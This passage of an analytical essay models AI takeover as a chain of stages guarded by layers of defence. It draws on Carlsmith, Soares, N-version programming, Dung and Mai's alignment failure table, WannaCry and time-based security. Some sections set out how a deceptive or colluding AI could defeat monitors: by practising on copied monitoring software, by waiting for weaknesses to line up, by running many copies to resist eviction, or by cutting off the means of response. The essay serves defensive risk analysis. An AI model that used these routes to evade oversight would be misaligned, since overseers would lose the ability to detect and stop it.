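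As the comparison with advertising shows, the method is reliable when the conditional probabilities can be measured. A shop can count how many people pay for what they put in their basket, but there is no way to count how many AI systems with hidden copies and stolen money go on to gain control of an army. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), an essay whose first example is AI takeover, claims that multiplying stages gives answers that are systematically too low, though its author was only 75% confident that the essay's claims were largely correct.

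Kaufman has the stronger argument about multiplication, because the chain rule is a theorem and an answer that is too low must come from a wrong conditional probability or a missing route. But Yudkowsky is right that people easily get these wrong, and the problem is worse for takeover because there is little evidence to correct them. Someone who gives an AI a 0.3 chance of controlling the army's systems should ask whether they would still say 0.3 after learning that it had already defeated its developer's security and avoided the police for a year.

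### Stages of an attack and premises of an argument

Not everything that people multiply in discussions of AI takeover is a stage. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out an argument with six premises, all of which concern the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that make plans and act on them.
2. There are strong incentives to build such systems.
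3. It is much harder to build systems with the aims their designers intended than to build ones with other aims that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems with unintended aims seek power over humans, with serious consequences.
5. This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for these and got about 5%. He later raised the total to more than 10%.

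Carlsmith's calculation resembles a kill chain, but not all of its premises are steps an attacker must complete. The first three describe the world in which an attack might happen, and if one of them is false, an AI can't try again and make it true. The second, for example, describes people's incentives, so an AI doesn't have to do anything to make it true. The stages of a takeover come mainly under the fifth premise, to which Carlsmith originally gave a probability of 40%. A measure that halved this figure would halve his total, just as halving the chance of success at one stage halves an attacker's overall chance.

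Carlsmith's original figures imply a 40% chance that a takeover succeeds once AI systems are already seeking power with serious consequences. Most of the reduction from 100% to his overall estimate of 5% comes from the possibility that no attempt ever becomes that serious, so it would be a serious mistake to read the 5% as the chance that an attempted takeover succeeds.

An attack fails if any indispensable stage fails, but an argument's conclusion can be true even if one of its premises is false. If the third premise were false, and building a safe system were not much harder, a careless developer might still build a dangerous one. In the discussion on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that his argument raised questions about the multiple-stage fallacy. He had added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises, and also in terms of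 the probability that each premise is false. He still wanted to divide claims into parts, because a single overall guess can hide how many things have to be true at once.

### Does survival also need everything to go right?

Some writers think humanity, not the AI, must succeed at every stage, so a single failure is enough for ruin. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (2022) puts the chance that advanced AI ruins humanity at more than 90%. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what human minds can. He thinks most of the possible outcomes are ruinous, and that humans will survive only if a lot of things go right, including the technical work, the conduct of the teams that build AI, and international coordination.

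This reasoning can go wrong in the same way as Silver's. Seven requirements, each with a 0.7 chance of being met, give a survival chance of 0.08, and a longer list would make survival look even less likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes this objection to arguments that add up many ways for something to happen.

Soares acknowledges that the requirements are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. A civilisation that solves one of these problems is probably competent, which makes it more likely to solve the others. The strong and weak attackers can stand for a competent and an incompetent humanity. Suppose the two are equally likely, and that a competent humanity has a 0.95 chance of meeting each of seven requirements and an incompetent one has a 0.45 chance. Humanity then survives with a probability of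 0.35, compared with 0.08 if the average chance of 0.7 is multiplied seven times. If there is only one chance in ten that humanity is competent, the probability of survival falls to 0.07, which is close to Soares's own view. His conclusion therefore depends much less on the length of the list than on his low opinion of human competence, for which he cites the American government's handling of COVID-19.

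Survival also has alternative routes, because not all of its requirements are indispensable. Soares concedes that good enough technical solutions might make coordination less necessary. He also treats an early AI with the wrong aims as almost certain to win. If its victory is less certain than that, every stage of its takeover attempt gives humanity another way to survive.

Soares could be right about the long run even if each takeover attempt is a chain. Humanity may need to avoid disaster with every dangerous system it builds, while each of those systems may need to complete several stages to succeed. The total risk would then depend on how many systems make an attempt and how likely each is to succeed, which we can't determine by calling the risk "disjunctive" or "conjunctive".

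### Barriers that depend on cost

Defenders often most need to know which stages are hard and whether AI will make them easier. Rodriguez and colleagues investigated this for cyberattacks with a *bottleneck analysis*. They first looked for difficult phases in the records of Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. They then chose thirteen very damaging or dangerous attacks from 2010 onwards and asked ten of Google's attack specialists to estimate how much time and money a typical Google expert without AI tools would need to repeat each phase.

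Rodriguez and colleagues count a phase as a bottleneck if it takes at least a tenth of an attack's total cost:

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

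An AI that made weaponisation free would save the attacker over a third of the cost on average, while free installation would save hardly anything. Help at the hardest stage also raises the chance of success the most. Suppose an attacker has a 0.9 chance of success at each of six stages and 0.1 at the seventh, which gives an overall chance of 0.053. AI that made the attacker perfect at the six easy stages would raise the overall chance only to 0.1, while AI that raised the hard stage to 0.9 would bring it to 0.48.

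If a defender's best barrier works by being expensive to get past, he could therefore lose most of his protection without noticing when that cost falls, because his records from previous years would still show attackers succeeding at a rate of 0.1.

The survey is only a rough guide to where this will happen. It measures what each phase costs, and a cheap phase can still be likely to fail. The thirteen attacks were chosen for their severity, so they provide little evidence about where unsuccessful attackers got stuck. Including a single case, the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which spies reached many organisations through a software supplier, also raises the average cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000.

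Anterola and colleagues find a similar pattern in biological weapons. AI helps most with finding information and planning, but an attacker also has to obtain materials and do skilled laboratory work. While these other stages remain difficult, even a lot of help with planning may hardly change the overall chance of success. They add that the difficult stages may be easier than they look, because some have several routes. Three independent routes with a 0.1 chance each give the attacker a 0.27 chance of completing the stage. Better design tools and automated laboratories are also weakening these barriers, so Anterola and colleagues treat the protection they offer as "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact".

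Some barriers to an AI takeover are practical limits that nobody designed as defences. For example, a human conspirator can't talk privately to a million possible accomplices, because it would take several lifetimes, but an AI could do it in a day if it had enough computers to run many copies of itself.

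## Layers of defence and the failures they share

A defender who has no perfect barrier for a stage can use several imperfect ones. An attacker then has to get past all of them, so each extra layer should lower the attacker's chance of completing the stage. The size of that reduction depends on whether the layers fail for the same reasons.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose three layers guard a stage, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand.

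Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a single cause, such as a power cut, that disables all three layers at once. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The power cut happens one time in a hundred. To fail one time in ten overall, each layer must also fail by itself on about 9.1% of the other occasions. The chance that all three fail is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107

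or about one in 93. Each layer is exactly as reliable as before, and somebody who tested them separately would notice no difference, but the three together fail almost eleven times as often.

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |
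| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

With the shared cause, the fourth layer achieves almost nothing, and no number of layers can bring the risk below one in a hundred. Better layers don't help much either. If each of the three failed by itself half as often, the chance that they all fail would drop only from one in 93 to one in 99. Halving the frequency of power cuts instead would reduce it to one in 174.

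In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. According to Ee and colleagues, that bomb had four safety mechanisms. The crash defeated three of them, because the fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft made two more useless. Only a low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion.

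### An experiment with 27 programs

The best-known test of whether separate safeguards fail independently comes from software. Installing three copies of a part can often make a machine more reliable because parts wear out at different times, but three copies of a program all contain the same mistakes. So in *N-version programming*, different people write their own versions from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong at the same time.

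Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, report that some supporters were confident enough that versions would fail independently to argue that each could be less reliable than a single program would need to be. Someone suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. Airbus already used two programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed.

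To test the assumption, Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million new cases and checked the results against a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

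Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened about 126 times if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. One of the Virginia programs failed 2,297 times in all and one of the Californian programs 936 times. These two failed together 325 times, compared with about two if their failures had been independent.

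The students made the same mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem hard. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several mistakes that others also made. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

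These programs failed together when they all received a difficult case, so a common cause need not be an event like a power cut.

### The dispute that followed

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor who promoted N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment. They said that it had measured a casual classroom process on a small problem, with too little testing, and that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, six teams had each written the same program in a different language. The researchers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair was identical.

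Nearly five years after the first results, Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults measures the wrong thing. A vote compares outputs, so what matters is whether programs fail on the same case, which the UCLA researchers had not tested. Some programs in the 1986 experiment had failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code. Knight and Leveson also thought the UCLA specification, which ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, gave programmers less freedom to differ than the specification in their own experiment.

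This is one side's account of the quarrel, but it includes evidence that is hard to dismiss. A team led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics, analysed 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one UCLA recommended. This team, too, found that the programs did not fail independently. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt and colleagues (1991) also warn against assuming that redundancy will work as well for software as it does for hardware that wears out.

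Voting is still useful. In the 1986 experiment, the average program failed on 0.07% of cases, while a vote among three failed on about 0.004%, a nearly twentyfold improvement. But if the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem they had chosen, and they thought more versions might still be reliable enough for some purposes.

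The assumption that failures are independent is hardest to justify when the required reliability is very high. American regulators want critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years of operation for a single system. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such levels, and that the arguments for assuming it without experimental evidence are too weak.

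N-version programming fell out of favour partly because writing every program several times was expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, though, they may well all reflect the same misunderstandings, as the students' programs did. Safeguards that all depend on one model's judgement may well fail together for the same reason.

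### Seven ways of making AI safe, and seven ways they could fail

Researchers can't stage large numbers of takeover attempts to see which safeguards fail together, so they have to reason about it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, do this for *alignment* techniques, which aim to give AI systems the goals and behaviour their designers intended. If one of these techniques works, the AI never attempts a takeover, so they act before the first link in the chain. OpenAI lists defence in depth among its safety principles and Google DeepMind also appeals to it, so it is important to know whether the layers fail in different ways.

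Dung and Mai chose seven techniques:

- Human feedback: people rate the model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- AI feedback: another AI does the rating, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor's flawed lessons.
- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a human picks the winner.
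- Representation engineering: researchers find the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification: a human splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger AI.

They then asked how each would cope with seven conditions, which they call *failure modes*. A condition counts if it gives the technique a non-negligible chance of failing:

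- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or the loss of performance.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in training, the AI starts pretending to share human goals.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate instead.
- Spread: training on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in general.
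- Judging: it is not much easier to evaluate an answer than to produce one.
- Generalisation: the AI draws dangerous lessons from its safety training, such as behaving well only in situations like those it trained on.

Their table marks the techniques as vulnerable or not:

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
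| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

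The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train their models, but they share five weaknesses. A company that used all three would therefore have much less protection than it would from three techniques that fail independently. For example, if its model learned to deceive early in training, all three might fail together.

Scientist AI and iterated amplification differ most from these techniques, but both are expensive. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies afraid of falling behind would pay for them, but think publicly funded projects might. They also see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition in the table to which both are vulnerable. But they knew of no highly capable general system trained by debate, and the two techniques may not work together.

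They conclude that a less reliable technique can be the better addition if it fails for different reasons, which is easy to miss when comparing techniques one at a time. Suppose a company's existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. If the company adds a second that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first fails too, both will fail together 5% of the time. If it instead adds one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, both will fail together only 2% of the time.

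Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and its details are shaky. Their discussion is more pessimistic than their table about two techniques. They say very high capability could defeat Scientist AI, and deception or collusion might undermine iterated amplification. They also call early deception the only weakness of representation engineering in one place, but call dangerous generalisation a key weakness elsewhere.

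Even a flawless version of the table would not provide a figure like one in 93. A "yes" may mean a slight chance of failure or a near certainty, and two techniques with the same weakness might still fail on different occasions. The list of conditions is also incomplete, and the study leaves out safeguards that work on a finished system, such as monitoring. Dung and Mai consider these safeguards promising because they are so different from the seven techniques studied.

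The main finding holds despite these problems because it doesn't depend on any single cell. Methods that rely on the same training process and kind of feedback are likely to share weaknesses.

### Layers that protect humanity as a whole

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers that a danger would have to get through to kill everyone. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive to rebuild. The chance of extinction is

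p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction.

Halving any of the three factors halves p, so they advise defenders to ask which one they can halve the most times with their budget. Defenders can do little to keep the damage from a large asteroid strike local, so they should spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. Where every layer can help, the cheapest improvements to each run out, so a defender with a large budget should spend a substantial part of it on each layer.

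Like the chain rule for an attacker's stages, the formula doesn't assume independence, but the advice about halving assumes that changing one layer doesn't affect the others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they left out such interactions, and mention that traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

They also discuss conditions that weaken several layers together, such as a regional war that makes governments less willing to cooperate. This happened on a smaller scale in the deadliest accident in aviation history, when two planes collided on a runway after a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there. Because of the congestion, planes could not use the separate routes for taxiing and take-off that would normally have kept them apart.

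An AI takeover would probably strain all three layers at once. Reliance on the AI could make governments slow to prevent a catastrophe and unable to respond to one. Resilience would help even less, because people who survived and rebuilt under the AI's control would not have regained their power.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the Swiss cheese model directly to AI, with four layers:

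- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives as destruction, but not a takeover that left people free in private. Destruction requires all four layers of defence to fail, so they estimate its probability by multiplying the layers' chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% per layer it is about 66%, and at 90% it is 0.01%. They consider the 90% estimates unreasonable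 and put the risk at 5% or more.

Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to the four layers as structurally independent, but later concede that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Both layers rely on fallible people and equipment, and an AI in conflict with humanity would be harder to align and oversee. The overlap probably goes further. Cappelen and colleagues think a ban would be difficult because countries and companies are in a race, and a race also discourages developers from paying for the expensive kinds of alignment that Dung and Mai favour.

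Their method can handle this, but only if people make each later estimate conditional on the earlier failures. Someone considering each layer separately might write down 50% four times. If the layers always failed together, the chance of destruction would then be 50%, eight times the 6.25% found by multiplying the four estimates.

Layers can also interfere with one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans more powerful systems, and by 2040 one of them gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the technology had failed in 2030, the disaster might have led to a ban. Preventing an accident still saves lives and may have little effect on the chance of a ban, so they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. They suggest working to ensure that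 accidents and near misses lead to restrictions. A successful layer would then strengthen the next one, provided that people took the near miss seriously.

### An attacker who looks for the holes

The Swiss cheese model describes accidents, but a simple calculation shows how much worse layers of defence perform against an attacker who looks for the holes.

Suppose each of three layers can be attacked in ten ways, only one of which works, and the attacker doesn't know which. Only one of the 1,000 combinations gets through all three layers, so an accident equivalent to trying one at random would succeed one time in a thousand. But an attacker can keep trying, and if he can tell which layer stopped him, he can keep the methods that worked and change only the one that failed. He then needs at most 28 attempts, and on average fewer than 15.

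Shared weaknesses also become more serious against a deliberate attacker. The power cut in the earlier example happened one time in a hundred, but someone trying to get past the three layers would cause it on purpose. A human attacker might similarly exploit an administrator's password that unlocks every safeguard, while an AI might exploit an official with authority over all of them or a monitoring system that would collude with it.

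Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recognise this difference by putting dangers in a separate class when an agent is deliberately trying to reach everyone, because the agent can anticipate people's survival plans and act against them.

But searching takes time and leaves traces. Suppose the defender has a 10% chance of noticing each failed attempt, and that noticing one ends the attack. An attacker who can solve the layers one at a time then has about a 28% chance of getting through. If the attacker learns nothing from a failure except that it failed, he has to search all 1,000 combinations, and his chance falls to 1%. So it helps the defender to reveal as little as possible about why an attempt failed. If the defender notices half of the failed attempts, even the better-informed attacker succeeds less than 1% of the time.

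This reply is good against an attacker who has to experiment on the defences themselves. It is weaker against an AI that can get a copy of the monitoring software and practise on it, or that helped to write the software. It also does nothing about an AI that behaves well and waits for the holes to line up, because such an AI makes no failed attempts for anyone to notice. Defenders can make waiting less useful by changing their safeguards from time to time, but a new safeguard with the same weakness as the old one would not help.

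### Dividing a budget between one stage and many

A defender with limited money could concentrate layers on one stage or spread them across several. Economists have studied games with a similar choice, in which the better option depends on how the targets combine.

In *Asymmetric Conflict* (2007), Derek Clark and Kai Konrad analyse a defender who has to hold every front against an attacker who needs to break through on only one. If the defender has a 75% chance of holding each of five fronts, he holds all five only 24% of the time. Clark and Konrad find that even a defender with an advantage on every front gains nothing on balance once there are enough fronts, and that he sometimes gives up without fighting.

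Dan Kovenock and Brian Roberson, in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (2018), compare groups of targets that fail if any one falls with groups that survive as long as one stands. If an attacker has an independent 25% chance of taking each of five targets, he defeats a group of the first kind 76% of the time and one of the second kind about one time in a thousand. In their model, when the attacker needs to defeat only one of several of these groups, he concentrates on a single group and picks it at random so that the defender can't tell where to prepare.

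A takeover attempt combines the two structures. Defenders need to block only one indispensable stage, but to do so they must block every option the attacker has for completing it. This favours putting resources into the stage with the fewest options. If many AI systems might make an attempt, humanity also has to defeat every one of them, which is Clark and Konrad's problem on a larger scale.

A small example shows when to concentrate. Suppose that an AI must complete two stages, A and B, and is certain to complete both if nobody defends them. Stage A has one option and stage B has three, and each unit of money halves the AI's chance with one option. With six units, the defender can do the following:

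| Spending | AI's chance if A has only one option | AI's chance if A has an undiscovered second option |
|---|---|---|
| All six on A | 1 in 64 | Certain |
| Three on A, three on B | 1 in 16 | 1 in 2 |
| All six on B | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |

If the defender is sure A is a choke point, he should spend everything there. But if he thinks there is more than about a 9% chance he has missed an option, an even split is safer. If that chance is 20%, for instance, the AI succeeds 21% of the time when he spends everything on A and 15% of the time when he splits the money.

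An undiscovered way around a stage is a common-cause failure, because if the AI finds it, every layer guarding that stage becomes useless at once, however many there are and however much they differ. Layers at another stage don't share that weakness, though they may share others, such as reliance on the same company, government or AI model. A defender who divides money between two stages should therefore check whether the people or systems guarding them could fail at the same time.

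## Repeated attempts, detection and response

A strong barrier at one stage can cut an attacker's chance of success to a few per cent, but an AI that fails may be able to try again. How much this matters depends on what the defenders do after stopping an attempt and how quickly they act.

### Blocking an attempt and ending a campaign

In the seven-stage example, a barrier at one stage lowered the AI's overall chance of success to 0.053. If the AI makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.947^20, or about 0.34, so it succeeds at least once with a probability of 0.66. The chance of at least one success passes one half at the thirteenth attempt. To keep the total risk from 20 attempts at 0.053, the defender would have to lower the chance per attempt to about 0.0027, roughly a twentieth of what the barrier achieved.

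If the barrier has no weakness that the AI could ever find, repeating the attempt won't help. The figure of 0.66 is more realistic if the AI tries something different each time or depends on somebody making a mistake.

The calculation also assumes that nothing happens to the AI after it fails. *Eviction* is a response that ends the attacker's whole campaign, and not only the attempt that somebody caught. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, d the chance that a failed attempt leads to eviction, and V the chance that the AI succeeds in the end, if it keeps trying for as long as it can. On its first attempt the AI may succeed. If it fails and avoids eviction, it is back where it started, with the same chance V as before:

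V = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)V

Solving for V gives

V = s / (s + d(1 − s))

| Chance that a failure leads to eviction (d) | Eventual success if s = 0.053 | Eventual success with a barrier twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.027 |

Unless the barrier is perfect, an AI that keeps trying and is never evicted is certain to succeed eventually. Making the barrier twice as good only raises the average number of attempts the AI needs from 19 to 38. If each attempt takes a month, the defender gains about another year and a half, which could be very useful if the defender spends it preparing.

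Even a modest chance of eviction changes this greatly, because the attempts end with whichever comes first, success or eviction. At d = 0.05, each attempt is about as likely to end in eviction as in success, so the AI eventually succeeds about half the time. At d = 0.5, eviction is about nine times as likely as success, and the AI eventually succeeds one time in ten.

The formula keeps s and d fixed, but both may change as the AI and its defenders learn. If the defenders could halve s after every failed attempt, the AI's chance of eventual success would stay at about 0.10, even if it were never evicted. The Lockheed Martin team did something similar in March 2009. They never got rid of the intruder, but they used each email to prepare for the next. An AI that learned faster than its defenders would raise s.

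Even human intruders can be hard to evict. A security team may wipe the computer where it detected the intruder without realising that he has already moved to another one. If the team removes him but doesn't change the passwords he stole, he can use them to get back in.

A developer that shuts down one misbehaving copy of an AI but keeps running thousands of others has likewise only blocked an attempt. To evict the AI, the developer would have to find any copies outside its control and withdraw or retrain the model. Even then, the developer's next model may also attack if it comes from the same kind of training.

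### WannaCry

WannaCry was a *worm*, a malicious program that copies itself between computers without human help. It began to spread on the morning of 12 May 2017, encrypting files and demanding $300 to restore them. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, and NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm that day.

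Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who was supposed to be on holiday, stopped it. (He is not the Eric Hutchins of the Lockheed Martin paper.) MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) describes how he came home from lunch at about 2.30 and got a copy of the worm. When he ran it on a test machine, it tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, so he registered it. He had already registered several thousand other addresses in this way, because the owner of an address can see which infected computers contact it.

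Marcus Hutchins had halted the attack without knowing it. The worm checked whether the address answered before doing any damage, and shut itself down if it did. (Hutchins thinks its makers were trying to detect researchers' test machines, some of which answer requests even for addresses that don't exist.) That evening an employee mistakenly told him that registering the address had set off the encryption on everyone's computers. He then tested the worm twice. It did nothing when the address was reachable, and encrypted his files when the address was blocked.

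This check was a choke point for the original worm. Every copy had to pass it, and one person blocked them all. But he warned the next day that the attackers could remove the check and try again. A second version with a different address was circulating by 14 May. In *WannaCry new variants detected*, Matt Suiche (msuiche, 2017) reports that he registered that address and stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading this version. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) describes a third version and a third registration on 15 May.

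By then somebody had made a version that ignored the check, and such versions soon became the most common. In *WannaCry Aftershock*, Peter Mackenzie studied 5.1 million attempts to infect customers of the security company Sophos in the last three months of 2018. The original file appeared in only 40 of those attempts. He found 12,481 different versions and obtained 2,725 of them, which together accounted for nearly 98% of the attempts. All 2,725 bypassed the check, but their encryption code was damaged, so they spread between machines without locking any files.

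The block at the choke point lasted two days before somebody found a way past it, and luckily that person did it badly. According to SearchSecurity, Marcus Hutchins said unskilled people had damaged the program while altering it, and another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, noted that somebody could restart the harm by repairing it.

Registering the address did not remove the worm from infected computers. The National Audit Office reports that between 15 May and mid-September the health service identified 92 more organisations whose computers were contacting the address, though some may have been doing so for security work. Mackenzie quotes one of the people who registered it as saying that it prevented about 60 million encryptions in June 2019 alone. Somebody has to keep the address online for as long as the original worm survives.

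Two months before the outbreak, Microsoft had released a patch for the vulnerability the worm exploited. Patched computers were safe from every version, including those that ignored the check. More than two years later, Sophos was still recording millions of attempts to infect unpatched computers.

### How long a barrier has to hold

A barrier that an attacker will eventually get through may still be good enough if somebody arrives in time. People who guard buildings have long planned this way. Betts (1990), in *Intrusion Detection Misconception*, advises planners to work out how long a response takes before they determine how long each layer delays an intruder. The security writer Winn Schwartau applied the idea to computers and called it *time-based security*, which he set out in *Time-based security explained* (1998). His rule is

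P > D + R

where P is the time for which the protection holds, D is the time it takes to detect the attack, and R is the time it takes to respond and stop it.

Schwartau illustrates this with robbers who smash the window of a jewellery shop. The police need 20 seconds to assess the alarm call, 20 seconds to contact a car, and between one and four minutes to get there, so the robbers count on about two minutes. If the alarm takes a second and the glass offers no protection, they have 121 seconds to take what they want. Glass that resisted a hammer for longer than that would defeat them, even if it eventually broke.

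A barrier gives defenders time to respond only if the attacker has yet to get through it when they detect him, so the position of the alarm matters as well as the strength of the barrier. Suppose a safe takes 30 minutes to drill open and a guard arrives ten minutes after the alarm goes off. If the alarm is on the street door, the guard arrives while the burglar is still drilling. If it is inside the safe, it goes off only after the burglar has finished drilling, and he has ten minutes to escape.

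Response is often the slowest part of a defence. In February 2014 a co-pilot hijacked his own Ethiopian Airlines flight and landed it in Geneva just after six in the morning. The authorities knew about the hijacking well before the plane landed, but the Swiss air force operated only during office hours, so it sent no fighter to meet the plane.

Schwartau also warns that the robbers might cut the circuits that call for help. In that case R has no limit, and no barrier is strong enough. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, describes an accident of this kind. In November 1982 NASA sent new battery software to its Viking 1 lander on Mars, and the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. Another update could have fixed the error, but the lander could no longer receive one.

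An AI that ran a government's communications, or the system for shutting down data centres, could put its opponents in the same position. Defenders would do better to keep a way of responding that doesn't depend on any AI they might have to shut down.

### What speed and numbers change

An AI could work much faster than a human attacker and run as many copies of itself, which would affect all three terms of Schwartau's rule:

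| | If the attacker is faster | If there are many copies |
|---|---|---|
| Protection (P) | Shorter where the delay consists of thinking or searching, unchanged where it is a physical wait | Shorter if the copies can divide the work |
| Detection (D) | Leaves less time to interpret the signs | Probably shorter, because more copies leave more traces |
| Response (R) | Unchanged, unless the defenders automate it | Longer, because the defenders have to find every copy |

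A bank that holds large transfers for two days delays a fast attacker as much as a slow one, but a puzzle that would take a human expert two days may delay an AI for only a minute.

Extra copies help an AI most by making it harder to evict. If defenders have an independent 99% chance of removing each copy, they will remove all of ten copies about 90% of the time, but all of a thousand copies only about one time in 23,000. Their chances are much better if all the copies run at one company that can cut them off together, which is another reason it matters where an AI can find computers.

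Human attackers already move too fast for many organisations. The security company CrowdStrike used to recommend detecting an intruder within a minute, understanding the attack within ten and ejecting the intruder within an hour. Marcus Hutchins's *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) cites CrowdStrike's newer finding that in 2025 criminals took 29 minutes on average, and 27 seconds at the fastest, to get from the first computer to another one or to gain greater privileges. A company that took the full hour would be too slow to stop the average intruder from doing this.

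Marcus Hutchins nevertheless rejects security vendors' common claim that AI is starting to let attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. Fast autonomous attacks are decades old. In 1988 the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under a day. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached nearly every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins reckons the WannaCry worm could have infected hundreds of computers in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

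He also thinks that defenders are trying to speed up the wrong part of the process. The 29 minutes have to cover everything from the first alert to containing the intruder, and in many companies the security team has to wait for other departments to agree on a response. If that takes half an hour, defenders will be too slow to stop even an average human criminal, although an AI may analyse each alert in a millisecond. He recommends letting software disconnect a computer automatically when the type of alert is rarely wrong, because the company can reconnect it afterwards. Better still, defenders can store passwords where an intruder on the machine can't reach them, however fast the intruder is.

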